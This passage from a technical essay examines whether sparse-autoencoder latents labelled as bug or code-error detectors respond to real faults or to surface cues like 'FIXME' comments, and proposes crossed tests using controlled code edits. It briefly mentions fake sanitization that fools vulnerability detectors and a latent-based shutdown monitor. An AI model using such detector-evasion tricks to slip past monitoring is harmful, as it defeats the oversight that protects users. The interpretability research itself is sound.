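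The prompts in these experiments also differ from the ordinary text that researchers usually use to label latents, because they ask the model to analyse code. When this request comes before the code, as in the prompt that Haroon and colleagues print, the activations on the code may already reflect the search for a bug.

The behavioural results show that names and comments affect the models' answers, so the models must represent information about them somewhere. The cue is therefore a serious alternative explanation for any bug latent whose examples contain both a cue and a fault. The results don't show how likely this explanation is for a particular latent, and only measuring that latent's activation can show whether it is correct.

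### Why a sparse dictionary may keep the cue

Latents probably learn surface cues partly because these cues are frequent. An SAE's training loss is an average over many tokens, so a latent lowers it mainly by improving the reconstruction of something that recurs. "Traceback" appears in nearly the same form in many passages, while a particular mismatch between a loop and the comment above it may occur only once.

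Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason that would apply even if cue and content were equally frequent. They studied latents that researchers had labelled as representing reasoning, where the cue might be a word such as "wait". (They also inserted such words into unrelated text, and many of the latents fired.) Their model of an activation has two parts:

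$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

The direction $\mathbf{v}_1$ represents the cue, which has the same strength *a* in every passage. The vector **g** represents everything that varies between passages, and it lies in *k* − 1 other directions, $\mathbf{v}_2$ to $\mathbf{v}_k$. All *k* directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each coordinate of **g** follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(*k* − 1). The squared length of **g** therefore averages 1 for any *k*, and the varied part, $b\mathbf{g}$, has an average squared length, or energy, of *b*².

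Now suppose that the dictionary already contains exactly these *k* directions. The activations $z_1$ to $z_k$ are the numbers that minimise

$$|\mathbf{h} - z_1\mathbf{v}_1 - \dots - z_k\mathbf{v}_k|^2 + \lambda\left(|z_1| + \dots + |z_k|\right)$$

Since the directions are at right angles, we can treat each coordinate separately. If **h** has coordinate *x* along some direction, we choose *z* to minimise $(z-x)^2 + \lambda|z|$. For a positive *x*, setting the derivative to zero gives *z* = *x* − λ/2, unless *x* is smaller than λ/2, in which case the minimum is at *z* = 0. Negative coordinates work the same way with the signs reversed, so the penalty moves every coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets those with magnitude below λ/2 to zero.

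The cue loses λ/2 once, because all of its strength is in one coordinate. The varied part is spread over *k* − 1 coordinates, each with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. As the number of dimensions grows, these coordinates shrink, and most of them eventually fall below λ/2. The ratio of the threshold to their typical size is

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Theorem 3.1 of Ma and colleagues gives an upper limit on how much of the varied part survives on average:

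$$\mathbb{E}\left[z_2^2 + \dots + z_k^2\right] \;\le\; b^2\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

The table gives the share of *b*² that remains when λ/*b* = 0.2, which makes *u* a tenth of the square root of the number of dimensions. The last column is the exact average under the same assumptions, $2\left[(1+u^2)Q(u) - u\,\phi(u)\right]$, where φ is the standard normal density and *Q*(*u*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *u*.

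| Dimensions of the varied part | *u* | Upper limit from the theorem | Exact average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.32 | no limit (the formula exceeds 100%) | 59% |
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

If the cue is as strong as the whole varied part (*a* = *b*), its activation is 0.9*b*, so it keeps 81% of its energy in every row. With 900 dimensions, the sparse code contains almost nothing but the cue, even though the two parts contribute equally to the original activation.

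Some SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations instead of using this penalty. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for them. If the code keeps *K* coordinates, the expected share of the varied part that it recovers is at most

$$\frac{K}{k-1}\left(2\ln\left(2(k-1)\right) + 2\right)$$

For *K* = 10 and 900 dimensions, this is about 19%. The cue survives as long as it is among the *K* largest coordinates.

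### Do faults in code fit the model?

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments. It assumes a perfect dictionary, so it can't describe how training chooses the directions. Its activations are the solution to an optimisation problem, whereas an SAE computes activations in one pass through its encoder. It also allows negative activations, which the SAE described earlier does not. Real variation between passages is unlikely to be spread evenly over hundreds of independent directions, and the value λ/*b* = 0.2 is only an illustration.

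The assumption that matters most for bugs is that the varied part averages to zero, which means that passages of the same kind have nothing in common except the cue. In code, this would mean that the model has no shared representation of "this program is faulty", only separate representations of a missing colon, an undefined name, a wrong operator and so on. If the model did have a shared direction for faults, with a steady strength *c*, the theorem's reasoning would apply to it exactly as it does to the cue. The SAE would keep it with activation *c* − λ/2 if *c* was larger than λ/2.

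So the theorem shows that an SAE favors whatever is stable, not that it must favor cues over faults. Whether a language model's representation of faults is stable is an open question. Faults vary as text, but many different ones lead to similar continuations, such as a traceback or a correction, so a general signal for faults would help a model predict text. The code error feature fires on several quite different errors, as one would expect from such a signal, but a latent for improbable tokens in code could do the same.

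The table above also suggests that a single class of fault is more likely to be kept than faults in general. If undefined names vary along only ten dimensions, 59% of that variation is kept. An SAE might therefore have several latents that each detect one narrow class of fault, alongside latents for cues, but none for bugs in general.

### A weak signal beside a large average

*SAGE* (Shan, Qian et al., 2026) argues that language models represent vulnerabilities, but so weakly that other information drowns them out, a problem it calls "Signal Submersion". According to the paper, this other information is mainly about what the code as a whole does, which it calls functional semantics, and not about the code's syntax.

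One paper calculates two vectors at each layer. The first is the average activation over all samples. The second, called the vulnerability direction, is the average over vulnerable samples minus the average over safe ones. In the deeper layers, the relative magnitude of the vulnerability direction falls below 5%.

If that is right, an SAE may also lose information about faults because the signal is too weak, since even a stable direction disappears if its strength is below λ/2. The 5% figure doesn't show that this happens, because it compares the signal with the average activation and not with the threshold. A large average doesn't necessarily make the signal hard to detect, because it is the same for every sample and a classifier can subtract it. A signal is hard to detect when it is small compared with the variation between samples.

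The vulnerability direction may also contain surface cues, because it includes any average difference between vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions. These could include length or the number of warning comments. Shan and colleagues call their decomposition descriptive, not causal, and say that "vulnerability signal" doesn't refer to a uniquely identifiable factor.

Their remedy is to train an SAE and a vulnerability classifier together, so that the labels influence which directions the dictionary learns. They report that this raises the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which random guessing scores zero, by up to 318% on unfamiliar data. The relative gain could be this large because the starting score was low. Success on unfamiliar data suggests that the classifier doesn't rely on cues specific to one dataset, but it could still rely on cues that many datasets share. Training on labels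 could even strengthen that reliance, because any cue that predicts the label improves its predictions.

### Why a good model should represent cues

A cue that is more common in faulty code than in sound code is evidence of a fault. Suppose that 5% of functions are faulty, and that a "FIXME" comment appears in 20% of the faulty ones and 2% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 functions, 10 faulty ones and 19 sound ones would have the comment, so it raises the probability of a fault from 5% to 10/29, or about 34%. A model that ignored the comment would make worse predictions about the code and the text that follows it.

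Comments also help with repair. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) found that models did best with comments in both training and testing. Even models trained without comments fixed more bugs when the test code included them, although the gain could be small. One version of CodeT5+ went from 3.26% to 3.73% exact matches with the correct repair. Models trained with comments came to depend on them somewhat, and did slightly worse on code without comments than models trained without them.

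People use these cues too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster. They are concerned with how a model weighs a name that conflicts with the code, and they don't argue that models should ignore names. Ma and colleagues also don't treat words and reasoning as opposites, since the words are part of how people express reasoning.

A latent that responds to "FIXME" can therefore be useful to a capable model, and even to a programmer as a warning. It becomes misleading when someone labels it "bug" and relies on it for code where the comment and the fault don't occur together. This mismatch can arise by accident, when a programmer fixes a function but forgets to remove the comment, or on purpose. The successful attacks in *SoK* included fake sanitization, which is code that only appears to make user input safe. A latent that had learned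 to treat such code as a sign of safety would fail to activate on the programs an attacker had disguised this way.

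## Why do a latent's strongest examples mislead?

Researchers can easily label a latent "bug" when it responds to "FIXME", because they usually choose the label from the passages that activate the latent most strongly. They run a large collection of text through the model, record the latent's activation at every token, rank the passages by their highest activation, and keep the top 20 or so. A person or a language model then reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. For instance, the examples that Templeton and colleagues print for each latent in Claude 3 Sonnet come from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, though readers can also open a larger random sample.

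The first problem is that the collection determines which cues and faults occur together. In a set of bug reports, most "FIXME" comments might sit beside a real fault, while in a well-kept project most might mark ideas for later. The same latent would look like a bug detector in the bug reports and a to-do detector in the project. Some latents don't fire at all in the wrong collection. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B for *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, about 15% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 never fired. With text closer to the dictionary's training data, only 1% never fired.

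Keeping only the top-ranked examples then discards nearly all the evidence. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about a million latents, of which at most roughly 300 are active on each token. At that limit, an average latent fires about 2,900 times in 10 million tokens, so the top 20 examples are less than 1% of its activations.

The strongest examples also mislead because a reader looking for a meaning will notice that a function is broken before noticing that every passage contains the same word. The word may even seem to confirm that meaning. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a real case of this outside code. An automatic label described one latent as "third-person singular verbs", but the latent fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. New texts based on the label failed to activate it.

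Finally, the ranking contains only passages on which the latent fired. It omits the faults on which the latent did not fire, so a label such as "bug" can describe a far broader category than the latent responds to.

### A latent that fires only on "FIXME"

In an invented collection of 100,000 functions, 5,000 are faulty. A "FIXME" comment appears in 2,000 functions, of which 1,200 are faulty. A hypothetical latent fires only on the word "FIXME".

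Of the latent's 2,000 firings, 1,200 are on faulty functions, so its specificity is 60%. That is 12 times the base rate of 5%, the share of faulty functions in the whole collection. Its sensitivity is 1,200/5,000, or 24%. About 12 of 20 randomly chosen firings will show a real fault, compared with about one of 20 functions chosen at random from the collection. A reader who finds 12 faulty functions among 20 would be right to think that the latent is related to bugs, but the relation exists only because programmers write "FIXME" beside them.

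Editing the comments shows the difference:

| Version of the collection | Functions on which the latent fires | Specificity | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As written | 2,000 | 60% | 24% |
| Every "FIXME" deleted | 0 | undefined | 0% |
| "FIXME" added to every function | 100,000 | 5% | 100% |

A latent that detected one common class of fault, with some false alarms, could also have a specificity of 60% and a sensitivity of 24% in the original collection. Those figures would stay the same after both edits, because the same 5,000 functions are faulty in all three versions.

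The strongest examples can be more misleading than a random sample of firings. Suppose the latent fires more strongly when the comment also contains the word "crash", which happens in 200 functions, 180 of them faulty. The top 20 will all come from these 200, so about 18 of them will show a real fault, even though the latent still responds only to words. Ranking by activation favors passages with several cues, which are often the most likely to contain a fault. The code error feature's example with `thisFunctionCrashes` is one such passage.

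### Strong and weak activations

Templeton and colleagues did check some of their labels on weaker activations. They asked Claude 3 Opus to compare a latent's label with passages on which the latent fired, and to rate each match from 0 to 3:

- 0: the label is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: the label is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted text
- 2: the label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the text near it
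- 3: the label cleanly identifies the highlighted text

They did this for four latents they had chosen for their straightforward meanings. The strong activations all matched the labels well, but the ratings fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on other bridges and monuments. A latent for transit infrastructure fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which holes to put parts through.

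Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for the decline. The model might use weak activations to represent low confidence or something related to the main concept. The dictionary might separate concepts imperfectly, or other latents might interfere. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low activations. They add that very weak activations probably don't mean much, and that rounding them to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

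The rubric wouldn't distinguish a real bug from the word "FIXME". A rater who saw "FIXME" highlighted in a correct function, and was asked how well "code error" fits, could reasonably give it a 3, because the comment is about an error. The rating measures whether the label and the text share a topic. To measure whether a latent detects faults, someone would have to check whether the code is wrong.

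They offer no comparable measurement of sensitivity, partly because unbiased text is hard to generate. They also note that many latents may represent something more specific than the examples reveal, in which case they wouldn't fire reliably on text chosen to fit the label. A latent for "FIXME" that was labeled "bug" would be one example. As a basic check, they found that the Golden Gate Bridge latent fired strongly on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. A bug latent is harder to check this way because no single text represents bugs in general.

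*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to naming latents after their strongest examples. Its author compares this to calling water "the drowning liquid". The post argues from Anthropic's own ratings that the Golden Gate Bridge latent is irrelevant to the bridge at its median activation, and that fewer than 10% of its activations are strong enough for the label to fit. The author sees the same problem in using latents for safety. If an operator shut down an AI system whenever its code error latent fired too much, there would be too many false alarms, because the latent also fires on many things that aren't code errors. A higher threshold would miss some real errors.

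The 10% figure is an estimate by eye from one graph of the bridge feature. The post offers no such data for the code error feature, and nobody else has published any. It is a reasonable guess that this feature's weak activations are also less specific, since that happened with all four latents that Anthropic rated, but how quickly specificity falls could differ a lot between latents.

One commenter agreed that a latent's maximum activations shouldn't define it, but replied that strength still matters. Removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones. Templeton and colleagues make a similar point, that the largest activations have the most influence on the model's behaviour. The commenter therefore proposed weighting each activation by its strength:

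$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\text{sum of activations where the concept is present}}{\text{sum of all activations}}$$

Suppose a latent fires 100 times on code errors with strength 10, and 900 times on other text with strength 1. Its ordinary specificity is 10%, but its weighted specificity is 1,000/1,900, or 53%. So the same latent can look mostly irrelevant or mostly relevant to code errors, depending on whether we count its activations or add up their strengths.

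The commenter also said not to ignore the weak activations, because later parts of the model may use them for other computations. If so, switching off the code error latent could damage abilities unrelated to errors. The post's author suggested that, for interpretation, it might still help to treat a latent as if it were off below about half its maximum.

The dispute is about whether the label fits the weak activations as well as the strong ones, so it doesn't address surface cues. If a latent fires with equal strength on every "FIXME", its specificity for faults is 60% with or without the weights, and no threshold improves it. The post's author also suggests searching a collection for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the latent's activation at each occurrence. Doing the same with "FIXME" would help more, because it would quickly show whether a supposed bug latent fires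 on the comment wherever it occurs.

### Labels from neurons to latents

Researchers interpreted single neurons from their strongest examples before doing the same with latents. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the sentences that most strongly activated neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to be about song titles in one dataset and historical events in another, though the sentences about events may have shared only a date at the start. Across four datasets, the neurons they studied showed an average of 2.5 different patterns each, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets each covering only a narrow range of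 possible English, and they recommended using several datasets.

Using several datasets to study a bug latent would help only if the link between cue and fault differed between them. Ten collections of open-source code might all contain "FIXME" beside real faults, and one collection without comments would be more informative than any number of such collections.

According to Paulo and colleagues, Bills and colleagues automated the procedure for neurons in GPT-2 in 2023. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, then used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A low score could reveal that a latent labeled "bug" really responds to "FIXME", because a model given the label "bug" should predict activity at the faulty expression, while the latent fires at the comment. But the model might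 just as easily predict activity at "FIXME", and then the wrong label would score highly.

Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) then tested such explanations of neurons more strictly. One test used an explanation to find new inputs that should activate the neuron, which Tian and colleagues count as a test of the explanation itself. According to McCann's (2026) summary in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Huang's group also found that a high score doesn't necessarily predict what happens when someone changes a neuron's activation. The first kind of test is directly relevant to bug latents, because new faulty code without any comments should activate a bug latent but not one for "FIXME". The second measures effects on the model's output, and a latent that responds only to cues can have the same effects as one that responds to faults.

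### Better samples and detection scores

Paulo and colleagues' pipeline for labelling latents shows a model 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the activating tokens marked. They compared ways of choosing the passages. Labels from the top examples alone were often concise and accurate for those examples, but failed to describe the rest of the latent's activations. Sampling evenly from all levels of activation could produce labels too broad to mean much. Sampling at random from a wider set gave labels that covered more of the activations but sometimes described the top ones less well.

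In the invented collection, sampling firings at random would give the labelling model a better chance of rejecting the label "bug". About 16 of 40 random firings would be sound functions with a "FIXME" comment, compared with about four of the 40 strongest, where 90% of functions are faulty. But the model has to recognise that those 16 functions are sound, and 32 tokens often won't be enough to tell. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on longer passages.

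EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, also tried asking the labelling model to list a few activating tokens before looking for general properties. That order should make a repeated "FIXME" harder to overlook.

Paulo and colleagues prefer to score labels with detection scoring, which is simpler than predicting the activation at every token. A judge model receives the label and a set of passages, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each passage. The set includes passages where the latent doesn't fire, so both false alarms and misses lower the score.

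Suppose the judge gets the label "faulty code", along with 50 functions on which the "FIXME" latent fires and 50 on which it doesn't. A judge that recognises every fault will apply the label to 60% of the first group. It will also apply it to about 4% of the second group, because 3,800 of the 98,000 functions without the comment are faulty. It is therefore right on 30 functions in the first group and about 48 in the second, for a score of 78%. A less careful judge, which also treats every "FIXME" comment as proof of a fault, is right on all 50 of the first group, which raises the wrong label's score to 98%.

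| Functions on which the latent is silent | Judge that goes by the faults | Judge that also counts "FIXME" as a fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen at random | 78% | 98% |
| Chosen from faulty functions only | 30% | 50% |

The label "the word FIXME" would score 100% in every cell, so detection scoring does favour the right label. But with random functions and the second judge, "faulty code" scores 98%, only two points lower. Somebody also has to propose the right label before the two can be compared, and a researcher who sees 98% for "faulty code" has little reason to look for another.

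The second row shows why the choice of silent examples matters. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) search for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the latent silent, and use them to try to refute labels that are too broad. They report that this exposes biases in existing methods. For a bug latent, the useful examples would be faulty functions without a cue. A search by similarity may not find them, since functions that resemble code with a "FIXME" comment may be sound, or contain "TODO" instead. The label "faulty code" would then keep a high score even when tested on close negatives.

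Paulo and colleagues also use fuzzing, which marks tokens in each passage and asks the judge whether the marks are in the right place. A label that identifies the right tokens but not the right contexts can score highly on fuzzing and lower on detection, so they recommend using both. For the "FIXME" latent, the location of the marks is a useful clue because they fall on the comment even when the fault is three lines further down. A strict judge given the label "faulty code" should reject these marks, but a lenient one will accept them for the same reason as in detection.

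They also found that some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the inputs that activate them. One of their examples makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. A latent that makes an error message more likely might also activate on a mix of inputs, such as undefined names, divisions by zero and tests that deliberately cause exceptions. A labelling model given only those inputs would probably label the latent "bugs".

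High scores also need to be compared with a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that random baselines remained competitive with a fully trained SAE on four important measures. McCann cites Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about programming, so its latents can't represent the difference between what a function does and what its author intended. Apparently, they can still score well by responding to particular tokens.

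Hand checks of automatic labels are rarer. *automating interpretability with agents 2* describes a check of the labels that EleutherAI's software gave to the first 50 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2. Of these labels, 38% had an identifiable problem. Some were too broad, too narrow or factually wrong, but others were correct and just unreadable, so fewer than 38% were misleading.

### Two latents with one label

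Even an accurate label may fit more than one latent. McCann analysed 722 hand-labelled latents from two small language models and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 latents across 18 layers. Some of the annotators' notes included qualifications that the short labels left out, such as that a latent fired mainly in scientific contexts. The label "bug" could easily cover one latent for undefined names, another for error messages and a third for "FIXME".

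McCann proposes a score that would penalise this. It compares two latents that often fire together, using passages on which only one of them fires. The judge sees one latent's label and must pick the passage that activates it. Suppose the "FIXME" latent is labelled "faulty code", and the dictionary also contains a latent for undefined names. One passage is a sound function with a "FIXME" comment, and the other has an undefined name and no comment. A judge that went by the label would wrongly choose the second passage, so the score would fall below the 50% expected from guessing. The method works only if the dictionary contains a suitable second latent, and McCann has not yet tested it with a judge model.

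### Generating new text

Tian and colleagues test sensitivity without labels by asking a language model for new passages that resemble the activating ones. To check that the new passages were fair tests, they asked people to compare some of them with the originals, without saying which were real. The raters saw 62 generated passages that had not activated the latent and called 79% of them indistinguishable from the activating examples. They said the same of 83% of real activating passages. So when a latent fails to activate on one of these generated passages, the cause is usually not a flaw in the text.

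Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries. For Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific latent can fire in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics latent may not fire on algebra because an algebra latent fires instead. Similarly, a general bug latent in a large dictionary might not fire on null pointers because another latent does.

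The score wouldn't distinguish "bug" from "FIXME", though, because passages modelled on examples with the comment will contain it too.

In the team's early experiments, adding an automatic description of the latent to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate it, which the team attributes to descriptions that are too general. This suggests a better comparison, between passages generated from the examples and passages generated from the label alone. A latent that responds to "FIXME" but is labeled "faulty code" should fire on most of the first set and few of the second. *SAEExplainer* uses text based on labels in this way, and the label "third-person singular verbs" failed that test. A language model asked for a buggy function may add a comment pointing out the bug, so the experimenter would need to remove such comments before measuring the latent.

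*SAGE: An Agentic Explainer Framework for Interpreting SAE Features* (2025; unrelated to the vulnerability detector of the same name) describes an AI agent that proposes several explanations for a latent and tests them by experiment. This could separate the two labels if the agent considered "FIXME" as a rival explanation and tried the same function with and without it.

### Reading the weights instead

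It is also possible to look for a token detector without any examples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, argue that labels based on top examples are correlational, since they summarise whatever text occurs together with the activation. Their alternative uses the model's weights. Each token *t* in the vocabulary has an embedding $\mathbf{w}_t$, the vector with which the model first represents it. The score

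$$s_{i,t} = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_t$$

measures how well that embedding lines up with $\mathbf{e}_i$, the encoder direction of latent *i*. If the highest scores belong to "FIXME" and its variants, the latent probably responds to the word itself, whatever its top examples look like.

The test can support the view that a latent responds to particular tokens, but can't rule it out. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and Deng found many latents with a clear group of matching input tokens in the first layers, but hardly any after the first third of the model. By then, the model has transformed the embeddings, so a latent as deep in its model as the code error feature could respond only to "FIXME" even if its encoder direction doesn't resemble that word's embedding.

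## How can one tell a cue detector from a fault detector?

The most direct way to tell a cue detector from a fault detector is to change the program and measure the latent's activation again. This also works in a model's middle layers, where comparing a latent's encoder direction with word embeddings reveals little. A controlled edit changes either the fault or the cue and keeps the other fixed. A crossed test uses such edits to build all four combinations of fault and cue, including a cue without a fault and a fault without a cue, which are both rare in ordinary code.

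For the misspelling `rihgt`, the four cells could be:

| Cell | Program | Result of `add(1, 2)` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | `def add(left, right): return left + right` | 3 |
| Cue only | `def add(left, rihgt): return left + rihgt` | 3 |
| Fault only | `def add(left, right): return left + total` | NameError |
| Both | `def add(left, right): return left + rihgt` | NameError |

For the code error feature, Templeton and colleagues reported only the last cell.

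The experimenter should fill in the last column by running each program in a new Python session. In an old session, `total` might already have a value, and the fault-only version would then return a number. The text given to the model should end right after the call, because a printed NameError would itself be a cue.

The experimenter next runs each version through a model that has a public dictionary, such as Gemma 2, and records the latent's largest activation on the tokens from the name after the plus sign to the end of the call. One function is not enough, so the experimenter must repeat the procedure on a few hundred others, with different misspellings and undefined names. Rerunning the same text adds nothing, since it gives the same activation.

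Comparing versions of the same function also holds its purpose fixed, so a latent can't pass the test by responding to the kind of function that tends to have faults.

### Cue effect, fault effect and interaction

Let *m* be the latent's mean activation in a cell. Three numbers then summarise the test:

$$\text{cue effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{\text{cue}} - m_{\text{neither}}) + (m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{fault}})\right]$$

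$$\text{fault effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{\text{fault}} - m_{\text{neither}}) + (m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{cue}})\right]$$

$$\text{interaction} = (m_{\text{both}} - m_{\text{fault}}) - (m_{\text{cue}} - m_{\text{neither}})$$

The cue effect is how much adding the cue raises the latent's activation, averaged over sound and faulty programs. The fault effect is how much adding the fault raises it, averaged over programs with and without the cue. The interaction is how much more the cue raises it in a faulty program than in a sound one.

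Here are four invented latents:

| Latent | Neither | Cue only | Fault only | Both | Cue effect | Fault effect | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| D | 0.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | −3.6 |

Latent A responds to the misspelling and latent B to the undefined name. Latent C fires only when a name is both misspelled and undefined, while latent D fires when it is either or both. C and D have the same cue effect and the same fault effect, so only the interaction between cue and fault distinguishes them. The interaction should therefore always be reported with the cue and fault effects.

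All four latents have nearly the same activation in the "both" cell, and all have 0.2 in the "neither" cell. Most ordinary code falls into these two cells. Suppose a collection of 1,000 functions has 900 with neither a cue nor a fault, 90 with both, six with only the cue and four with only the fault. Latent A would average 4.4 on the faulty functions and 0.2 on the sound ones, a gap of 4.2. Latent B would average 4.2 and 0.2, a gap of 4.0. A researcher who ranked latents by this gap would choose A as the better bug latent, even though it is the cue detector.

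Ma and colleagues measure such gaps with Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two group means by the pooled standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. This helps in comparing latents whose activations have different scales, but it can make a weak effect look strong. If activations within each cell have a standard deviation of 0.4, latent A's fault effect of 0.4 gives *d* = 1, which counts as large, although its cue effect is ten times as big. With 100 functions, the standard error of that fault effect would be about 0.04, making it highly significant too. One therefore needs to compare the fault effect with the cue effect directly, in the latent's own units.

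### Edits that keep the behaviour

Ma and colleagues set two further conditions for a latent that supposedly represents reasoning. It should not activate on text that contains phrases typical of reasoning but no reasoning, and its activation should hold steady when someone rewrites a passage without changing the argument. For a bug latent, the first condition means that the cue effect should be small. Testing the second requires a wider set of edits that change a program's text but keep its behaviour.

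*Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) describes five of these edits for Python. The table lists them and two simpler ones, along with one way each can spoil a crossed test.

| Edit | Example | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renaming a variable | `sum` becomes `uoWIfiQc` | The random name is a new cue |
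| Removing a comment | Deleting `# skip the first entry` | The comment may have stated the intention |
| Reformatting | Changing the spacing | In Python, indenting a `return` can move it inside a loop |
| Mirroring a comparison | `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2` | The new order is less common |
| Swapping branches | `if x > 0` becomes `if not (x > 0)`, with the two branches exchanged | The condition is now harder to read |
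| Changing the loop | A `for` loop becomes a `while` loop with a counter | A `continue` can skip the line that advances the counter |
| Unrolling the loop | A copy of the last pass follows the loop | The copy may contain a slip |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska count an edit as preserving behaviour if the new program still gives the expected output on every example in a test suite. This is a weaker standard than behaving the same way on every input. Their example function sums the even numbers in a list. If an experimenter unrolled the last pass of its loop and mistakenly made the copy add odd numbers too, any test whose list ended in an even number would still pass.

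Even the cue-only version of `add` behaves like the original only for some calls. Python lets a caller name the arguments, and `add(left=1, right=2)` fails when the parameter is spelled `rihgt`. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance on which calls the two versions must agree, and include only those calls in the text given to the model.

*Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2020) notes that one of its seven transformations leaves normal executions unchanged but alters how the program handles errors. This is especially relevant to bug latents, because a latent that responds to error handling could react to this edit for good reason, and the test would count the reaction as evidence that it is not a fault detector.

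Renaming needs the most care, because a function's name can be part of its specification, as with `add` and `subtract`. It is safer to rename only local variables and put the same written description above every version.

The model may also wrongly predict what a rewritten program does. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested how well nine models predicted program outputs. The predictions often changed after these edits, and accuracy fell most after loop unrolling. If a model wrongly predicts that a correct, unrolled program will fail, a latent that represents the model's assessment of the code may fire on it. Prompting the model for the output of each version, in a separate run, helps distinguish this from a response to the layout.

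### Edits that change the behaviour

Software engineers already have a large stock of small edits for the faulty cells, from mutation testing. A tool makes a small change to a program, and the tester checks whether the program's tests detect it. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains the terms: the changed program is a mutant, the pattern of the change, such as replacing `==` with `!=`, is a mutation operator, and a test that detects the change "kills" the mutant.

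*Comparing Mutation Coverage Against Branch Coverage in an Industrial Setting* (2021) lists a reduced set of 12 mutation operators, which replace, insert or delete arithmetic, relational, logical and similar symbols. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* (2026) uses others, such as changing a constant by one, swapping two arguments, negating the condition of an `if`, or calling `max` instead of `sum`. According to *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022), mutations typically imitate human errors. Many of these edits produce a program that runs to the end but returns a wrong answer. The published tests of the code error feature don't include this kind of fault.

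But some mutants have no fault. This function returns the largest number in a list:

```
def biggest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

Suppose a function finds the largest number by comparing each number with `best`, the largest so far. Changing `>` to `<` makes it return the smallest number, but changing `>` to `>=` doesn't affect the result, because the function only does the extra step of replacing `best` with an equal number. The second change produces an equivalent mutant, which behaves like the original on every input. Shu and colleagues cite estimates that 4–39% of mutants are equivalent. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* cites 10–23%, and a manual check of 100 "stubborn" mutants for that paper found 11 equivalent ones.

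Equivalent mutants in the faulty cells would make a good fault detector look worse. If a fifth of the supposedly faulty programs were sound, latent B's fault effect would fall from 3.8 to about 3.0. *LittleDarwin* (2017) points out that no program can correctly decide for every mutant whether it is equivalent, because of the halting problem (no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish).

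A crossed test doesn't need to settle whether every mutant is equivalent to the original. A mutant that gives a different answer on even one valid input is not equivalent, and if the original was correct on that input, the mutant is wrong. If a mutant agrees with the original on every input tried, it may or may not be equivalent. *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL* discards such mutants, and an experimenter can do the same when filling the faulty cells.

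Haroon and colleagues came close to a crossed test, using both planted faults and edits that preserve behaviour. However, they applied these edits only to programs that already contained a fault, so they covered only the "fault only" and "both" cells. Their results therefore show how often a cue makes a model miss a real fault, but not how often it makes a model report a fault in correct code.

### What the model has read so far

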